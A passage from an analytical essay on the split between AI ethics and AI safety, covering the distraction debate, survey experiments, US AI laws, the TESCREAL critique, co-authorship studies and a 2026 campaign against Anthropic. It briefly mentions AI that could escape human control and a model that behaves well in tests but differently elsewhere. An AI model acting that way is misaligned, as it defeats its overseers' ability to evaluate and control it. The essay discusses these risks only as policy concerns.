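Other measures do conflict. Someone who fears that an AI could escape control, or help a terrorist, has reason to oppose letting companies release models for anyone to download. Richards and colleagues object that such limits could make AI systems less transparent and help monopolies. Promising to care about both problems doesn't settle that disagreement, because a government still has to decide whether to allow the release.

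Whether such a limit is justified depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Richards and colleagues compare the case for worry with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell justifies a religious life. If an outcome is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs every ordinary concern. The comparison is a fair objection to arguments that treat extinction as infinitely bad, but worry about extinction doesn't depend on that assumption. A one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion deaths equals eight million deaths on average, which would put it among the larger problems governments deal with.

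A critic who wants to set the risk aside therefore has to show that its probability is far lower than that, or that nothing useful can be done yet. The Noema essay tries to do both. It argues that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, and that people would notice the economy becoming automated enough to run without them long before the process was complete. It compares extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which is possible but gets little money because it is so unlikely. Readers who agree will see most work on extinction as a distraction, unlike those who put the risk at 10%. Calling that work a distraction therefore assumes an answer to the question LeCun and Bengio were debating.

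### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

Whether attention to extinction has reduced attention to other harms is a separate question that facts can help answer. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a December 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who had noticed that people on both sides asserted an answer without looking for evidence. Grunewald works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people worried about extinction.

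Grunewald first considered whether talk of extinction had distracted policymakers from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of distraction, but gave it less weight than the executive order because an international summit has good reason to focus on dangers that cross borders.

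He then looked at Google searches and found that interest in AI ethics organisations, their best-known researchers and most present harms held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. He also built a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in searches about extinction went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. For most other topics he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Grunewald said that the model's assumptions were false, because it left out other things that probably influenced the searches.

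His third measure was Twitter followers. Critics of extinction talk gained them at least as quickly as before, and Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan each saw a sudden jump around the time extinction was in the news.

Fourth, the Ford and MacArthur foundations gave major grants in 2023 to organisations that work on present harms, and ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. He warned that foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so any loss of funding might not have appeared yet.

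Last, he considered environmentalism, where people seldom accuse climate campaigners of distracting from habitat loss or air pollution. He found this comparison less reassuring than others had, because many people in AI care about present harms but doubt the long-term threat, and few environmentalists take the equivalent position.

Grunewald considered each kind of evidence weak but thought that together they gave "some reason" to doubt the distraction argument. ChatGPT drew so much attention to AI that nearly every related topic could grow, so none of this evidence rules out that research on bias would have grown even faster if newspapers had written less about extinction.

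### The survey experiments

An experiment can address that limitation by comparing people who read about extinction with similar people who did not. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three such experiments, all run online in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

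Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

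Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. If attention were a fixed quantity, these ratings should have fallen. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

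Only one result, from the second experiment, supports the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop isn't trivial, since relative to the length of the scale it is about two-thirds as large as the main effect in the first experiment. After correction, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, which was larger and in which each person rated more statements, ratings rose by 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly ±0.3 points for that estimate, which makes a true drop of 0.42 unlikely, at least among Americans.

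Some supporters of AI safety thought this settled the question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says of the distraction claim that it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments measured opinions after one brief exposure, and people can rate several dangers highly without giving anything up. A parliament with one free week before its summer break, or a foundation that has already promised most of its budget, has to make trade-offs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open its effect on funding and regulators.

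Some also doubt how well talk of extinction holds the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and communications groups, argue that it has not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern rises more readily when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Laws and money since 2023

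American legislatures have advanced laws on both kinds of harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems. Its milder successor, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act are both mainly about catastrophes. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers (November 2026).

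In May 2025 the federal Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In October, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. He also vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The veto was a defeat for one of AI ethics' main causes, but Newsom objected to the bill because it put too broad a burden on businesses.

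A bigger obstacle to both kinds of law has been the wish to develop AI quickly. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, including its provisions on both bias and dangerous models. By March 2026 he had accepted some regulation to protect children and limit electricity prices, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, but his plan also sought to override any state AI regulation. That would threaten SB 53 as much as a state law against biased hiring software.

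There is less evidence about funding. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz funds, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. That October, ten foundations including MacArthur and Ford announced $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects people's jobs, education and democracy. These announcements cover different periods and purposes, so they don't show how research money is divided between the two fields, but they make it hard to argue that funders have abandoned present harms.

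Limited resources are still a reason to choose between studying extinction risk and studying present harms. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that more urgent harms should come first, especially as researchers' resources shrink. Both fields are small compared with the industry they study. The $200 million that philanthropies promised in 2023 was less than 1% of that year's investment in generative AI. But a university with one post to fill may still hire a safety researcher instead of someone who studies bias, and national totals would not show that choice.

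## What does the TESCREAL critique claim, and did AI ethics and AI safety stay divided?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced both hopes of an AI utopia and fears of an AI apocalypse to the same seven overlapping movements and beliefs, which they called TESCREAL, an acronym of the seven names. Their critique focuses more on where talk of extinction came from than on its effects, which are the subject of the distraction argument.

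Torres had been a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. The acronym began as a convenience, Torres said in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru. The two were writing a paper on the influence of these ideas and found it unmanageable to list every connection each time they named someone. Nick Bostrom alone was a transhumanist, a former participant in the Extropian movement and a founder of longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru was already using the word on social media when Torres explained it on 15 June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The seven parts are:

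- Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically, for example by living indefinitely or gaining new senses.
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, which began in the late 1980s and has mostly merged into the others.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will make technology advance faster than people can comprehend.
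- Cosmism, which in its modern form is the hope that people will merge with machines, settle space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism, which here means the community around LessWrong, a website for improving human reasoning that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.
- Effective altruism, the movement to do the most good.
- Longtermism, the priority given to the long-term future.

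The Financial Times and other publications picked up the word "TESCREAL", and Marc Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Gebru and Torres's paper came out in the journal First Monday in April 2024.

### From eugenics to systems nobody can test

The paper begins with eugenics. Followers of Francis Galton tried to change populations over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Genetic engineering later raised the prospect of altering people within a single generation. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres regard transhumanism as eugenics by these newer means. The biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was also president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

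Gebru and Torres also find the old prejudices in today's communities. They point to a preoccupation with IQ, approving citations of Charles Murray, whose work they consider scientific racism, and a racist email that Bostrom sent to an Extropian mailing list. Bostrom has apologised for it, though Torres thinks the apology inadequate.

They also point to Jaan Tallinn, who invested early in DeepMind, a leading AGI company, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which later asked such companies to pause. Musk and Altman, who helped to found OpenAI, each have ties to several of the seven movements. Gebru recalled that ten years earlier many researchers had laughed at people who talked about AI as a demon, and she could avoid those people. By 2023, she said, they were behind much of the field's funding. She gave the example of Anthropic, which had received hundreds of millions of dollars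 from effective altruists, and said that such people were "preventing me from doing my job".

Gebru and Torres then argue that people who seem to be enemies want the same future. Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone if it is built under anything like present conditions, while Andreessen thinks developing AI is a moral obligation. According to Truthdig, both belong to a tradition that hopes for abundance, an end to death and trillions of people living among the stars, many of them as digital minds. They differ over how likely AGI is to destroy humanity first. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's opinion that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

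Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with well-defined uses instead of AGI, because an engineer has to know what a system is for to test it properly. A hospital can check software that reads X-rays by counting the tumours it misses. But a company that aims at AGI promises a system for any task, and Gebru and Torres write that "one cannot design appropriate tests" for such a system.

This argument holds up better than the rest of the paper, and it doesn't depend on the history. It shows that no set of tests can cover every use of a general system, but not that all such systems are unsafe. Testers can still look for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, and a company can block uses it hasn't tested. AI safety researchers face the same difficulty, since a model that behaves well in their tests may behave differently elsewhere.

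### Replies to Gebru and Torres

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label explains something. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research and Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

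Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a shared creed. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. Torres's definition of a TESCREAList makes this mistake more likely because it includes anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, so almost every longtermist qualifies. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper about the assumptions behind talk of AGI, likewise names Gebru and Torres among sceptics who risk treating what they criticise as more uniform than it is.

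Torres also calls the ideology dangerous. Bostrom has calculated that the future could contain at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people, and if their happiness counts as much as anyone's, almost any sacrifice today could seem worthwhile. Brennan answers that hardly anyone acts on such calculations. Philosophers generally treat arguments based on tiny chances of enormous benefits as paradoxes to be solved, and most people who worry about AI expect the danger within decades.

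Brennan argues that longtermists disagree with Torres about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it", using climate change as an example. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. On that figure alone, Brennan argues, a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think other threats, including AI, are more likely to kill everyone.

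That goes too far. Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about how much to give up now for people who may never exist. Brennan also unfairly traces the critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress". Torres has called for slowing or halting innovation, but the argument about testing doesn't depend on that. Brennan says little about either testing or eugenics.

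The argument from eugenics history has a different weakness, because an idea's origin can't settle whether it is true. Galton also pioneered correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software, and his beliefs don't make their results wrong. A bad origin is still a reason to check whose interests an idea's inventors overlooked. Bristow and colleagues apply the philosopher John Rawls's point that people can share a general concept, such as justice, and hold rival conceptions of it. Gebru and Torres attack one conception of AI safety, which gives AGI a special place in human history. A person can reject that conception and still want to keep powerful AI under control.

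The critique helps explain how the AGI companies began. It shows why people who feared superintelligence paid for attempts to build it. They thought a safe version would bring about the best possible future. The critique explains less about the industry's present growth. Torres acknowledged in 2023 that Microsoft and Google also wanted profit. Investors can also fund AI companies without having any view about posthumans. In November 2026, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

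The history of these movements also does not establish how probable a catastrophe is. Hinton became afraid by comparing neural networks with brains, so a critic has to show what is wrong with that comparison, regardless of what Huxley or Bostrom believed.

### Had the two fields ever been one?

By the summer of 2023, journalists were asking about a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety. Emily Bender objected to the word in an essay that July. In a passage reprinted by OODA Loop, she wrote that a schism breaks up something that was once whole, and that the two fields had never been one. She was right about the history, since they grew out of different disciplines. Bristow and colleagues quote her explanation that elites worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI until everyone else has.

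Her remark was typical of the complaints they collected from both fields. People in AI ethics said safety researchers put probabilities on disasters without evidence and didn't explain how they would happen. They saw safety researchers as mainly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds who claimed to speak for all humanity. They also thought this group was better organised and better at getting sympathetic people into influential positions, while companies had punished some people in AI ethics for raising present harms.

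Safety researchers complained that critics mocked them instead of answering them. Critics had called their concern a fetish and a pseudo-religion, and had dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering that the models might become the basis of autonomous agents. The models have since become that basis, so the safety researchers were right on this point. Bristow and colleagues withhold some of their references to protect individuals, so readers can't check every accusation.

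They attribute only part of the conflict to misunderstanding. Another cause is that AI safety researchers generally expect people to build uncontrollable agents eventually if the technology keeps developing, while AI ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Safety researchers also tend towards utilitarianism and try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Finally, ethics researchers hold developers responsible for what their systems do, whereas safety researchers often see developers as caught in a race that no one company can stop.

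Even so, people's views don't divide neatly into two camps. People who agree about rogue AI may disagree about whether companies should release their models freely, or whether those companies have too much power. Accelerationists, security specialists and open-source developers fit neither camp, and people on both the political left and right take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously. The usual labels are also misleading. Calling bias a "near-term" problem wrongly suggests that it will soon go away, and using "safety" to refer only to extinction excludes harms such as a wrongful arrest caused by faulty software.

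Lazar and Nelson (2023) wanted to change what "AI safety" covered. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models. *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in Science that July, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions that build and use it. Lazar and Nelson thought this approach was necessary for future dangers as well as current ones. Tegmark's example of a superintelligence that perfectly obeys a murderous owner supports their argument, because the engineers have solved the technical problem and people still die.

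### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields were. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then linked people who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with just one paper. In the resulting network of 4,564 authors, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

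If authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have been within one field, so the preference is real. But the 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the separation. Just over half of the authors in the network, 2,328 people, had mixed records, with keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations stayed within safety, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed within ethics. If there are only two groups, those percentages imply about 36 links across the fields and 77 between ethics authors for every 100 between safety authors. That puts 177 of 213 links, or 83.1%, within a field, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. Leaving them out would remove the people who connect the two fields.

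Roytburg and Miller call the connection between AI ethics and AI safety fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. However, the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network rather than the division between the fields. Better evidence of a gap is that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

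Researchers can also engage with the other field's work without co-authoring papers with its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score AI ethics and AI safety papers on how directly they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the concerns of both. Of the 3,536 papers whose full text they could obtain, 95.4% were classed as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 were attempts to connect the two, and 32 were openly confrontational. Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational, while safety papers were more likely to take one of the other two approaches.

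Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring can't show whether it was deliberate. A paper on bias in lending software may never mention rogue AI simply because the topic is irrelevant to it. The quarrel that was visible on Twitter and in newspapers hardly appears in the research, where fewer than one paper in a hundred attacked the other field. Researchers in both fields also worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so they have practical problems to work on together.

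### Attempts at reconciliation

Bristow and colleagues suggested ways to reduce the hostility. One institution could give different departments responsibility for different risks. Researchers could test disputed claims, as the survey experiments on distraction later did. People could also say publicly when they agreed with the other side, since a concession from an opponent is harder to dismiss. By 2024 broad groups had signed open letters on specific subjects, such as restricting non-consensual deepfakes and legally protecting independent researchers who test AI systems.

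The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists to bring AI safety and AI ethics together, but Roytburg and Miller found that its calls for papers still tended to sort the two subjects into separate tracks.

Bender has not moved closer to AI safety. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she denies that the term has ever referred to a coherent set of technologies. She argues that protein prediction, chess programs and chatbots are separate, purpose-built systems, and that companies group them together so that fluent text makes all of them look intelligent. Her claim that the systems are separate is less true than it was, because a single language model can now translate, write software and solve mathematical problems. She also cites Gebru and Torres's account of TESCREAL with approval. If she is right that "AI" names a marketing idea, a field devoted to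 controlling future AI has little to study, and researchers in a joint programme would have to begin by disagreeing about its subject.

Some people from the two fields have nevertheless found a common opponent. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety led a campaign against the company, whose chief executive had signed the center's sentence on extinction in 2023. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it admits could escape human control, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Gebru and Torres had similarly written in 2024 that companies pursuing AGI call themselves safety organisations while building unsafe products and centralising power.

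More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Max Tegmark, Nate Soares and Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, the name under which he promotes effective accelerationism, also signed. *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) lists him beside the Nobel and Turing laureates. Chowdhury's signature doesn't show that AI ethics researchers in general have joined forces with the Center for AI Safety. Soares thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone and Verdon wants faster progress, so a text that both could sign had to avoid saying whether anyone should build superintelligence.
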